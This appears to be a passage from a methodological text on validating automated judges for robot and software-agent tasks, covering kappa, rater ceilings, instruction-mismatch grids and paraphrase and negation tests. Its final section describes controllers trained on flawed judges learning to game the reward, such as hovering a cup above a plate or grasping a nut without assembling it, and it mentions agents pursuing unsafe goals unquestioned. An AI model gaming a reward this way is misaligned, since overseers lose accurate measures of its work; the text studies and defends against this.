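### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who guess will still agree on some attempts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two gave their verdicts independently while each kept the same overall share of successes. In the table above, the human labels are 50 per cent successes and the judge's verdicts 38 per cent, so

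p_e = 0.50 × 0.38 + 0.50 × 0.62 = 0.50

κ = (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Kappa depends on the mix of attempts as well as on the judge. If the same judge, with the same error rates, scored 1,000 attempts of which 100 were successes, it would match the human label on 876. Raw agreement would rise from 0.78 to 0.88, but kappa would fall from 0.56 to 0.45. Kappas from samples with different shares of successes are therefore hard to compare. Publishing the four counts avoids this problem by letting readers calculate whatever measure they need.

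### The ceiling set by the raters

When people disagree about an attempt, at least one of them is wrong, and a judge that is always right must disagree with that person. This limits the agreement that any judge can reach. Suppose that half the attempts succeed, that each rater is right with probability a, and that all mistakes are independent. The kappa between two raters is then (2a − 1)², and the kappa between one rater and a judge that is right with probability j is

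κ = (2a − 1)(2j − 1)

A perfect judge (j = 1) has a kappa of 2a − 1 with each rater, which is the square root of the kappa between the raters. If raters are right 90 per cent of the time, the kappa between them is 0.64, and a perfect judge's kappa with either of them is 0.80. A judge with a kappa of 0.75 might look mediocre, but it would be right about 97 per cent of the time.

The agreement between two people therefore determines the limit for a judge but does not equal it. Comparing the judge with the majority verdict of several raters raises that limit. With three raters who are each right 90 per cent of the time, a perfect judge would reach a kappa of 0.94.

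Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, report agreement among human raters and between those raters and a judge of software agents. Three of the researchers labelled 48 attempts, all by one agent. They recorded whether the agent had pursued an unsafe, ill-defined or impossible goal without stopping to question it, and whether it had carried the goal out. Kappa among the three (Fleiss's version, which allows more than two raters) was 0.82 for the first question and 0.83 for the second. Between the judge and the majority label, it was 0.82 and 0.91. The reported precision and recall imply 0.86 and 0.87 instead, though the average across the two questions is the same. The judge's slightly higher agreement doesn't show that it was better than the people, because a majority label contains fewer mistakes than one person's labels. An agreement study can't show that a judge is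 better than its labels, because it counts an error by the judge whenever the judge is right and the label is wrong.

The ceiling matters most on hard attempts. When Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges of software agents, the strongest looked adequate on the full set. On a subset of 284 hard attempts, where the three raters had mostly disagreed, the best judge was right less than 70 per cent of the time and the average was 52 per cent. The judges' most common mistake was to accept a failed attempt because the agent had declared the task complete, a literal case of tracking the description. It is fairer to compare the judges' accuracy on these attempts with how often a single rater matched the reviewers' final verdict than with 100 per cent.

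### Agreement on harder robot tasks

Tian and colleagues used RoboArena's scores to measure how agreement varies with the kind of task. They tested three judges that give a reward for every frame: ReWiND, GVL (here with GPT-5) and Dopamine, a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict rewards. They summed each judge's rewards over an attempt. For every pair of attempts at the same task that the evaluator had scored differently, they checked whether the sums ranked the two in the same order as the evaluator's scores. They chose this measure over value-order correlation because a judge can have a high value-order correlation and still miss a bowl that the robot topples on the way.

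The judges ordered 72 to 77 per cent of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects. The figure fell to the low or middle 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position. For tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, it was 52 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

The earlier examples of the spilled nuts and the lid that hit the bowl suggest that the rewards follow movement towards the goal even when something goes wrong on the way. Both are only illustrations, and these percentages exclude the collision because the researchers filmed it on their own robot.

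Some of the decline may come from inconsistency in the human scores. The measure counts a pair scored 50 and 52 as heavily as a pair scored 0 and 100, and a second evaluator might well reverse the order of the closer pair. People may also find tool use harder to rank than pick-and-place. Having a second person score a few hundred of the recordings would show how closely people agree on each kind of task. That agreement is the ceiling for the judge, and 0.62 would look much better against a ceiling of 0.75 than against one of 0.95.

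Adding up the rewards can also favour longer videos. An attempt that stays at a reward of 0.5 for 40 frames scores 20, while one that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 in 20 frames scores about 10. Unless the videos have the same length, the average or final reward would be a fairer score.

Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures, which they condensed from the evaluators' comments, made little difference. Adding images of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks, where failures are easy to see, but not on tool use. Accuracy on tool use and pouring improved by about 10 per cent only when the examples also included a reward for every frame.

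GVL, rather than a person, labelled those frames. The researchers had it score a pair of attempts ten times, kept a set of rewards that ranked the pair as people had, and used the rewards for the worse attempt as the example. The results support their argument that judges need examples of real failures. But the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks, and even a 10 per cent gain would raise accuracy on tool use to about 0.7 at most.

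### Agreement on attempts and agreement on rankings

Researchers often need a judge only to find out which controller is better. A judge can identify the better controller despite many errors on individual attempts, and even a few errors can make it choose the wrong one. In the hypothetical example below, each controller makes 100 attempts.

| | True successes | Successes according to judge 1 | Successes according to judge 2 |
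|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 60 | 54 | 38 |
| Controller B | 50 | 56 | 35 |
| Attempts judged correctly | – | 94% | 63.5% |

Judge 1 misses six of A's successes and passes six of B's failures, perhaps because B tends to stop with the cup just above the plate. It is right about 94 per cent of attempts and still ranks the controllers in the wrong order. Judge 2 misses half of all successes and passes a fifth of all failures, but it treats both controllers alike. If r is a judge's recall, f its false positive rate and p a controller's true success rate, the reported rate averages

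f + (r − f)p

This rises with p whenever r is greater than f. A judge with the same error rates for every controller will therefore rank the controllers correctly, given enough attempts. To check a ranking, an evaluator should estimate the error rates separately for each controller.

In *RobotArena ∞*, the crowdworkers and the judge ranked six controllers in exactly the same order, which had a 1 in 720 chance of happening at random. Unlike most judges discussed so far, this one also received the positions of the robot and the objects from the simulator. Jangir and colleagues found that its scores correlated better with human scores with this information than with images alone. The match is good evidence about the order of these six controllers, but it does not measure how often the judge is wrong about a single attempt.

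Wu and Gao also compared the ranking of seven controllers in generated video with their ranking on RoboArena's leaderboard, and found a rank correlation of 0.75. Two unrelated rankings of seven would agree that well about 3 per cent of the time. The success rates from generated video differed from the real ones by only 1.7 percentage points on average, although the judge had missed a third of the successes in the real recordings. The small difference doesn't mean that the individual verdicts were accurate, because the judge's missed successes and false successes cancel out when the true success rate is near 23 per cent, and errors in the generated videos may have offset others.

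Another approach is to validate the whole evaluation pipeline. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, built robot stations that test controllers day and night. A fine-tuned vision-language model answers a question about the final image, such as "Is the drawer open?", and a separate controller returns the scene to its starting state. A station can run about 500 attempts a day, with around three calls for human help. The researchers report that the results closely matched those of evaluations people ran by hand, and that the system was more reliable than simulation.

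Comparison with carefully reset attempts can expose faults that a test of the judge alone would miss. If a reset leaves the drawer open, the next attempt to open it counts as a success even if the robot does nothing, although the judge's answer about the final image is correct. Zhou and colleagues trained another model to detect failed resets, but only this comparison can show whether it catches enough of them in practice. Their validation covers only the five tasks they set up, and a new task needs its own training images and check.

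A ranking can reflect outcomes accurately and still be misleading about skill. Jangir and colleagues report that the controller Octo scored well in one group of simulated scenes by slowly lowering its arm onto the workbench, where the target object was. The other controllers explored more and failed. (Elsewhere in the paper, a different controller has the highest score in these scenes, so the account may refer to an earlier run.) If the task was to reach the object, the judge was right to give Octo a high score, and people who rated only the outcome would have agreed. The crowdworkers compared controllers in a different group of scenes, so the exact match between their ranking and the judge's is not evidence about this case. Moving the object and running Octo again would show that it had succeeded by accident.

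### When people are fooled too

Human raters can also mistake appearance for outcome, which is a serious objection to using them as the standard. Suppose that 100 attempts to put a cup on a plate include 50 successes, 40 obvious failures and 10 in which the cup is behind the plate but appears to be on it. If the raters and the judge all work from the same low camera, they may all pass the same 60 attempts. Kappa would then be 1 both among the raters and between the raters and the judge, however many raters there were, even though the judge had passed a fifth of the failures.

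The ceiling calculation assumed that mistakes are independent, but here they are shared. One warning sign is a judge that agrees with individual raters more closely than the ceiling allows. If two raters agree at 0.64 and the judge agrees with each of them at 0.90, the judge is probably repeating some of their errors, unless the sample is so small that chance could explain it. This sign doesn't appear when all the raters make the same mistakes, as in the cup example, because they then agree perfectly with each other too.

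A better safeguard is to measure the raters' own errors. The evaluator can stage 20 or 30 known failures, such as by placing a cup behind the plate by hand, and mix the recordings in with the rest without telling the raters. If the raters catch nearly all of them, their labels are a sound standard for failures of that kind. If they mark many as successes, they need another camera angle or a chance to inspect the scene. If neither is possible, the evaluator needs to measure the outcome directly instead of relying on human labels.

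## Testing with held-out, negated and mismatched instructions

A judge may agree with measured outcomes and careful raters on familiar instructions and still fail on new ones. People use language to control a system because it lets them give new instructions, so the judge needs testing on held-out instructions, meaning ones not used to train the controller or tune the judge. It also needs testing on instructions that are deliberately wrong for the attempt, because a judge that takes the instruction into account should give the attempt a low score.

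### Two questions behind one score

Suppose a robot that has learned to put cups on plates receives the new instruction "set the mug on the saucer", and the judge scores the result 0.9. The controller may have followed the new instruction and the judge may have scored the result correctly. Or the controller may have put the mug on a plate, as it did in training, and the judge may have scored it highly because the picture shows a mug on some crockery. A low score is just as ambiguous, since the controller may have failed or the judge may have given a low score to a success. ZapGPT's eight unseen prompts raised the same difficulty.

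An independent check of the outcome can show separately whether the controller and the judge generalise. The controller generalises if its true success rate does not fall on held-out instructions, and the judge generalises if its error rates do not rise. The judge can score old recordings against new instructions, so testing it requires no new attempts, provided that someone works out which recordings satisfy those instructions.

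The controller can also be tested without a judge. *MESA* (2026) uses logs of which task the robot completed to build a confusion matrix, a table of the tasks requested against the tasks done. π0.5, a general-purpose controller, completed the wrong task more often than a diffusion policy did, although it performed better overall. This is probably because it grasps and places objects well, so it finishes a task even when it chooses the wrong one. Its mistakes were concentrated on a few pairs, such as picking peaches or tomatoes instead of apples, while the diffusion policy seemed to pick wrong objects almost at random. A judge that accepts any neat placement would overrate both controllers, and would overrate π0.5 more.

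### The instruction-by-outcome grid

To test the judge, the evaluator builds a similar grid by having it score every instruction against every recorded outcome, including mismatched pairs. The evaluator determines which outcome each recording shows by measuring it, regardless of the instruction the controller originally received. Here are the average scores of two invented judges.

| Judge | Instruction | Clustered cells | Scattered cells |
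|---|---|---|---|
| First | "cluster" | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| First | "scatter" | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Second | "cluster" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Second | "scatter" | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Both judges give the matched pairs 0.90 or more. Anyone who tested the judges only on those pairs would rate the second one slightly higher, although it gives every pair nearly the same score.

Call the four scores of one judge a, b, c and d, reading along the rows. The interaction term is

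I = (a − b − c + d) / 4

It is 0.175 for the first judge and 0.01 for the second. On a scale from 0 to 1 it can't exceed 0.5.

The other ways of combining the four numbers measure something else. The average, (a + b + c + d)/4, shows how generous the judge is. The instruction effect, (a + b − c − d)/4, shows whether it favours one instruction whatever the picture, and the outcome effect, (a − b + c − d)/4, whether it favours one kind of picture whatever the words. Now suppose that a judge's score is just a part f that depends on the words plus a part g that depends on the picture. Its interaction term is

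[(f₁ + g₁) − (f₁ + g₂) − (f₂ + g₁) + (f₂ + g₂)] / 4 = 0

A model-based judge can strongly favor some instructions and some pictures, and give high scores throughout, without comparing the picture with the instruction. Only the interaction between instruction and picture in the scores shows whether changing the instruction changes how the judge ranks the pictures.

Whether 0.01 is distinguishable from zero depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose the judge scores 30 clustered and 30 scattered pictures under both instructions, and the difference between a picture's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. The standard error of the interaction is then 0.2 × √(2/30) / 4, or about 0.013. The second judge's result could easily be chance, while the first judge's is more than 13 standard errors from zero.

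A high interaction doesn't show that the judge works for every instruction, though. If "cluster" scored 0.90 and 0.20 while "scatter" scored 0.50 on both kinds of picture, the interaction would again be 0.175, but the judge would be useless for scattering. A controller trained on the score follows one instruction at a time, so the judge has to be right for each instruction separately. The evaluator should therefore publish the whole grid of scores.

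### Two grids for robot judges

In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) built a grid pairing videos with instructions from 20 real robot tasks. Their judge's score is the log probability that a vision-language model assigns to the word "True" after a statement that the video completes the instruction. They rescaled the rows and columns until each summed to one, which removes general preferences for particular videos or instructions, then averaged the share on the diagonal, where video and instruction match. Chance would give 0.05. TOPReward reached 0.420 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.376 with a 32-billion-parameter model. Robometer, a judge trained on robot videos, reached 0.149.

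On 150 successful attempts, TOPReward's mean score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with one from another task. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 19 and 0.6 per cent, so the instruction clearly affects the score. The effect may come mainly from the nouns, however, because an instruction from another task may name objects that are not in the video, and a judge can then give it a low score without identifying what the robot did.

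A grid for a cabinet with several drawers removes that clue. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Robometer to rescore the same frames from 3,584 simulated attempts at "open the middle drawer" with other instructions.

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the top drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
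| Open the bottom drawer | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The first two rows give an interaction of −0.02, slightly in the wrong direction. The highest score in the grid went to a mismatched pair, in which the instruction was "open the bottom drawer" and the robot had opened the middle one. Every score under the cup instruction was close to zero, so a test with only unrelated instructions would have made Robometer look reliable. Luo and colleagues conclude that it recognises the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B, the judge that Lee and colleagues trained, has the same fault. Under "open the top drawer" it gave 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one.

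The preference for the middle drawer may arise because attempts on it look more like a drawer opening. That drawer had to open by at least 54 millimetres to count, while the top drawer started partly open and needed to move only another 20. Such an outcome effect would explain why the left column is higher in the first three rows, but not why the word "top" did not reverse the order.

### Seven tests

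Drawers show that the choice of wrong instruction matters. The following tests each change one thing.

| Test | Example | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Gather into one group" for "form a cluster" | Score changes no more than on a repeated call | Verdict changes |
| Negation | "Do not form a cluster" | Ranking of attempts reverses | Ranking stays the same |
| Opposite | "Scatter" | At most one of the two instructions scores high on a picture | Both score high |
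| Swapped object or relation | "Put the plate on the cup" | Low score for a cup on a plate | Score hardly changes |
| Out-of-scope request | "Play some music" | Low score on every attempt | High score for a tidy picture |
| Blank or unrelated evidence | Black frames, or another task's video | "Cannot tell", or a low score if that is not an option | A verdict of success |
| Text alone | The usual prompt without images | No better than chance within each instruction | Nearly as accurate as with images |

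Negations and opposites need different rules. Exactly one of "form a cluster" and "do not form a cluster" describes any given picture, so if the scores are probabilities, they should add up to about 1. "Cluster" and "scatter" can both be wrong, as when the cells end in four clumps, so their scores may add up to less than 1 but not more. The first invented judge responds to the words, but its scores of 0.95 and 0.55 for the same clustered cells add up to 1.5, so they are not probabilities.

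*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the largest paraphrase test so far. It uses 2,390 recorded attempts by real robots, each paired with about nine wordings of the instruction, and has judges score them from 1 to 5. The table shows how often a judge gave the same attempt a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another. The last column gives the mean error against human scores for the third kind of paraphrase, which turns an action into a goal or the reverse.

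| Judge | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action or goal restated | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.483 | 0.563 | 0.607 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.271 | 0.329 | 0.314 | 0.817 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.153 | 0.204 | 0.300 | 1.015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.051 | 0.144 | 0.164 | 0.970 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.034 | 0.102 | 0.114 | 0.453 |

In one example, a judge gave a score of 1 for "pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "after picking radish, place in pink bowl". Neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably helped. RoboReward's lead may be partly due to familiarity, because its developers assembled the benchmark that the attempts come from.

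A judge can be stable without being accurate, for example by always answering 3. But instability does harm that may not show in the mean error. Flash-Lite and Sonnet have the same mean error in the last column, but when each picked the best of 20 attempts, Sonnet's choices had an average true score of 3.98 and Flash-Lite's 3.22, barely above the 3.16 of a random choice.

Some of the contradictions may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. Jeung and colleagues used three models to filter the wordings. In a sample of 210, the filter passed 169, and people objected to one of those. At that rate, about 5 per cent of attempts with nine paraphrases would include a faulty one. The lowest figures in the table are therefore hard to tell apart, though 0.6 is far too high for faulty paraphrases to explain. About seven wordings per attempt revealed most of the contradictions that 15 did. Repeating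 the original wording as often is also useful, because a judge whose answers vary from call to call will contradict itself without any paraphrase.

### Word order, relations and negation

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that models which match images with text often ignore how the words fit together. It contains 400 sets of two images and two captions, and the captions in each set use the same words in a different order. For example, one caption is "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and the other puts the plants around the lightbulb. A model gets the group score for a set only if it prefers the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. None of the models tested did much better than chance.

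The same year, *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) reported a test with more than 50,000 cases. CLIP was right 56 per cent of the time on spatial relations, 61 per cent on verbs and 62 per cent on which object had which property, where guessing would be right half the time. Another model, BLIP, preferred "the grass is eating the horse" to the correct caption with a probability of 81 per cent. The paper also explained why earlier tests, which asked models to find the matching caption in a large collection, had missed this weakness. Most models did nearly as well on those tests after the words of every caption had been shuffled, because the wrong captions usually mentioned different things, as the cup instruction did in the drawer grid.

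*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) argues that the group score makes models look worse than they are. It proposes counting a set as correct if the scores of the two right pairings sum to more than those of the two wrong ones, which is equivalent to requiring a positive interaction term.

| | Winoground group score | Positive interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% | 50% |
| SigLIP-B16, a model similar to CLIP | 10.25% | 67% |
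| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 91.38% |

SigLIP does worse than guessing on the first measure, the group score, but better than guessing on the second, even though both use the same scores. Those scores partly reflect which caption belongs to which image, but SigLIP's general tendency to score some captions and images higher often outweighs this. The second measure is therefore useful for testing whether a model contains the information at all. It can't help a judge of a single robot attempt, because matching requires two images and two captions known to form pairs. The group score is the better guide to how a judge will perform. GPT-4.1 scores 69.75 per cent on it, below the 85.5 per cent estimated for people.

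Models that judge robots also confuse relations. Lee and colleagues report that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt at moving a toy monkey on top of a towel, although it ended with the gripper holding the monkey above the towel. Chen and colleagues found a related problem when they scored a video by the probability the model assigned to the full text of the instruction. This worked less well than using the probability of "True", and they suspect that a word such as "apple" becomes probable as soon as an apple is in view, whether or not the robot has peeled it.

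The large tests of negation date from 2025. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested models on 79,000 examples from images, video and medical data, and found that they often performed at chance. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models 7,379 negated questions, and the models did much worse than on the original questions. Results first declined and then improved as models grew, so a pass by one model is weak evidence about a smaller or larger version of it. Newer judges may have overcome the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 handled the xenobot study's negated instructions well for most behaviours, but that result covers only one judge looking at plots. An evaluator can test another judge with a few dozen calls.

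### Taking the evidence away

A judge can also go wrong by relying on the instruction and neglecting the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about pictures without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described the missing pictures more than 60 per cent of the time, and most did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time when given instructions typical of evaluations. Without images, four models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks. A small text-only model, trained on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, beat the leading image models and radiologists on that benchmark's test set.

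For a robot, this could mean that the judge keeps reporting successes after a camera fails. A similar failure appears in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a study of whether images support statements. Given a black image and a statement about a man washing dishes indoors, the model invented visual evidence for the statement.

A text-only test should keep the judge's normal prompt and leave out only the frames, because models in Asadi and colleagues' tests did markedly worse when told that there was no image and asked to guess. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) offers a measure called the Image Reliance Score, which is the judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it.

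A low reliance score can come from the test set as well as the judge. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts to pick up a cup and in 10 of 100 attempts to insert a plug. A judge that ignores what the robot did and scores every cup attempt 0.9 and every plug attempt 0.1 has an AUC of 0.90 over all 200 attempts. Its AUC within either task is 0.5, so reporting results separately for each instruction exposes the problem.

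In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), images raised accuracy by between 0.012 and 0.773, depending on which of ten subject areas was tested. Other studies found that models do use images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), a blank image made judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition. The models in *Seeing without Looking* (2026) fell almost to chance without an image, but their accuracy hardly changed when the image was badly degraded. A judge can therefore pass a blank-image test and still miss the detail that decides success, and only staged failures would reveal this.

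A change in the score isn't enough either, because it may go the wrong way. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested judges that labelled sentences as figurative or literal, first from the text alone and then with an image illustrating one sense. If the image's content had no influence, about half of the changed labels would have moved towards the sense shown, but for six judges fewer than 40 per cent did.

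*RynnValue* (2026), a model that estimates how far a robot is from finishing a task, was trained partly on videos paired with wrong instructions so that it would learn to detect mismatches. Lee and colleagues relabelled instructions for a similar purpose. Judges trained this way need to be tested on kinds of mismatch that were absent from their training, such as the right action on the wrong drawer.

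### When the goal is an appearance

Some of these tests also apply when there is no hidden outcome. ASAL, the method in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024), adjusts simulations such as Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, to raise their images' CLIP score for a prompt. If someone asks for a pattern that looks like coral, appearance is the whole goal, as with the kneeling humanoid.

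The grid is still useful. If the pattern found for "coral" scores as high under "spider's web" as the web pattern does, the search has found a pattern that CLIP scores highly in general. People can check the same thing by matching the pictures to the prompts. A prompt for "a cell that heals itself" would need a different test, because a still picture of an intact cell can't show whether it heals. The evaluator would have to damage the cell and measure whether it recovers.

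In a later version, described in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a second model writes new prompts as the search proceeds. These prompts are not held out, because the search then optimises the simulation for each of them.

### Writing the held-out set

Near-duplicates of training instructions are the most common way to spoil a held-out set. The robot experiments in *The Lie We Tell* (2026) used four training instructions for one task, including "place the block inside the box" and "put the block into the box". Testing with "put the block inside the box" would show almost nothing about how the controller handles new language. It helps to record what is new in each held-out instruction (the wording, the object, the relation, a combination of familiar parts or the whole behaviour) and to report results for each kind. Comparing the embeddings of held-out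 and training instructions from the controller's own sentence encoder will catch duplicates that are worded differently.

The test instructions should be written by people who have not seen the training instructions, the judge's prompt or the controller's results. Someone who knows that the robot handles drawers well will tend to write about drawers. If a language model writes the paraphrases, it should not be the judge, because its own phrasing may be easier for it to judge. Independent writers can still leave clues by accident, for instance by describing the successful attempts in more detail than the failures. The text-only test and using every instruction with both successes and failures each catch this.

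Each pair of instruction and attempt then needs its own judging session, and the sessions should run in random order. Otherwise the judge can compare the instructions, as it could in the xenobot study, and the grid may show an interaction that disappears when the judge is given one instruction at a time. Thrush and colleagues likewise showed people one image and one caption at a time. Judging a small part of the grid both in separate sessions and in a shared one will show how much the scores depend on each other.

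The number of instructions matters more than the number of attempts at each, because thirty runs of one instruction still test only that instruction. If a judge passes on all of eight independently chosen instructions, it could still fail on as many as 31 per cent of such instructions, at 95 per cent confidence. Bringing that limit below 10 per cent takes 29 instructions without a failure. Anyone who rewrites the judge's prompt after seeing the results needs a fresh set of instructions, because the old set has helped to tune the judge.

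## Checking the score while a controller is trained on it

The checks so far use attempts recorded in advance. Training a controller on the score changes its behaviour in whatever way raises the score, so the controller may start producing failures that were rare or absent when the evaluator measured the judge's errors. Training can therefore teach the controller to fail even if the judge passed every earlier check.

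### What training does with a false positive

Suppose a controller succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts early in training, and the judge passes 66 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures, the rates that Wu and Gao found for theirs. In 1,000 attempts there are 50 successes, of which the judge passes 33, and 950 failures, of which it passes 95. Only 33 of the 128 rewarded attempts, about 26 per cent, are real successes. In general, the share is

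rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where r is the judge's recall, f its false positive rate and p the controller's success rate. For half of the rewarded attempts to be real at this stage, the judge could pass no more than about 3.5 per cent of failures.

Rewards that are mostly wrong can still train a good controller, depending on which failures the judge passes. In a simple form of training, the controller copies the attempts that the judge passed in the previous round, in the same proportions. One judge might pass 10 per cent of failures at random. Another might always pass one kind of failure, holding the cup above the plate, and reject all others. If a tenth of the early failures are of this kind, both judges start with the same error rate.

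| Round | Random errors: judge passes | Random errors: real successes | Hovering: judge passes | Hovering: real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 5% | 13% | 5% |
| 1 | 24% | 26% | 91% | 26% |
| 2 | 49% | 70% | 94% | 19% |
| 3 | 63% | 94% | 96% | 13% |
| 4 | 65% | 99% | 97% | 9% |

When the judge's errors are random, a real success passes more often than any failure does, so successes come to make up most of the attempts. In the second case, hovering passes every time and a real placement only 66 per cent of the time, so hovering comes to make up most of the attempts, and the worse controller ends up with the higher score. The judge is right on 89 per cent of round 0 attempts in both cases, but by round 4 of the second case it is right on only 6 per cent.

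An evaluator who used the same judge for training and testing, as in ZapGPT, would report the 97 per cent. A controller with few options has less room to exploit the judge. The xenobot controllers trained on scores, for example, could choose only the shortest or the longest pulse.

### False positives from similarity scores

Some early evidence of this problem comes from judges that compute cosine similarity. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents on three games with rare rewards: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game; Minigrid, a navigation puzzle; and Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. The agents received the game's own reward and a second reward from a judge for following an expert's written walkthrough. One judge, Pixl2R, scored the current frame, and the other, ELLM-, scored changes over a stretch of play. For comparison, other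 agents received a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which requires no instructions.

| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, plus novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
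| ELLM- with BiMI, plus novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

On its own, neither judge's reward helped the agents more than adding no reward, and in Minigrid and Crafter both rewards made the agents clearly worse. (BiMI is the researchers' remedy, described below.) A map of the rewards in Montezuma showed that agents earned them across much of the room, even for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues trace these false positives to two weaknesses of cosine similarity. It depends more on shared words than on the resulting state, so "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" come out as very similar. It is also largely insensitive to how the parts of a task fit together, so a controller can earn a high score for "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" by only picking up the tool, or by doing the two steps in the wrong order. To test for both weaknesses, the researchers took matched pairs of play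 and instruction and reversed the play, negated the instruction, swapped two steps or cut one out. The judges still gave the altered pairs high scores.

They also argue in theory that false positives harm learning more than false negatives. The argument treats the judge's reward as an estimate h(s) of the reward that an agent can still collect from state s. The estimate is pessimistic if, at every state,

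max_a [r(s, a) + γ E h(s′)] ≥ h(s)

where a is an action, r the game's reward, γ a discount on later rewards and s′ the next state. Looking one step ahead then never lowers the estimate. An earlier theorem limits how far an agent guided by a pessimistic estimate can fall short of the best possible one. According to Huang and colleagues, false negatives leave that limit in place, while a single false positive can break the condition and raise it. But this is a result about the worst case. A judge that never rewards anything is perfectly pessimistic and teaches the agent nothing.

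A more direct test used two artificial judges with known errors. The first failed to reward x per cent of the states that deserved a reward. The second rewarded all of those states but also gave a one-off 0.1 for reaching other places that covered x per cent of the map. The false rewards lowered the agents' final scores more. However, the same x can mean different numbers of errors. On a map with 1,000 locations and ten states that deserve a reward, 20 per cent means two missed rewards for the first judge and 200 false ones for the second.

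BiMI pays out only once, when the similarity first reaches a threshold q, and pays less for instructions that the judge recognises often:

reward = max(1[similarity ≥ q] − p(l), 0)

The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and p(l) is the share of time steps in the previous round at which the judge marked instruction l as fulfilled. When the condition holds, the reward is 0.98 for an instruction marked as fulfilled at 2 per cent of steps and 0.40 for one marked as fulfilled at 60 per cent. The researchers choose q so that a set share of genuine matches pass. This limits the number of missed successes but not the number of failures that pass.

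BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid but lowered it in Crafter. Adding the novelty reward to BiMI produced the best results in Montezuma, but in Minigrid the combination was hardly better than novelty alone, and in Crafter it was worse than no added reward. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that games with such rare rewards may exaggerate the harm of false positives, since partial credit can sometimes help an agent explore.

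### Different judges in the same training setup

Newer judges that answer a question about a video can fail in the same way. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a controller using Qwen3-VL-8B's answers about whether a simulated arm had completed a task called Assemble-Nut. Over several hundred thousand steps, the reward climbed while true success stayed at zero. The judge often reported success once the gripper had picked up the nut, so the controller could earn reward without finishing the task.

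Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before training begins, using three to ten successful demonstrations. The researchers cut each demonstration off at every time step and label each clip by whether the task was complete at that point. A second model looks at a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the judge's mistakes, then proposes a new wording. The new wording replaces the old one if it raises

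TNR + 0.01 × TPR

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR the share of finished clips that it passes. With these weights, one percentage point of false positives costs as much as missing every success. A judge that always answers "no" scores 1.00, and a search that reaches such a wording rarely recovers, so the researchers run several searches and keep the best result.

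On a can-moving task, the new wording lowered the false positive rate on these clips from 26.1 per cent to zero, but it also lowered the share of successes recognised from 100 to 68.8 per cent. If the original rates held for whole attempts by a controller that succeeds 5 per cent of the time, only 17 per cent of the rewarded attempts would be real successes. At the new rates, all of them would be. However, the new rates were measured on the same clips that guided the search, and those clips come from only three demonstrations. Every failure clip is also the beginning of a success, so the clips can't show how the judge would treat a dropped can.

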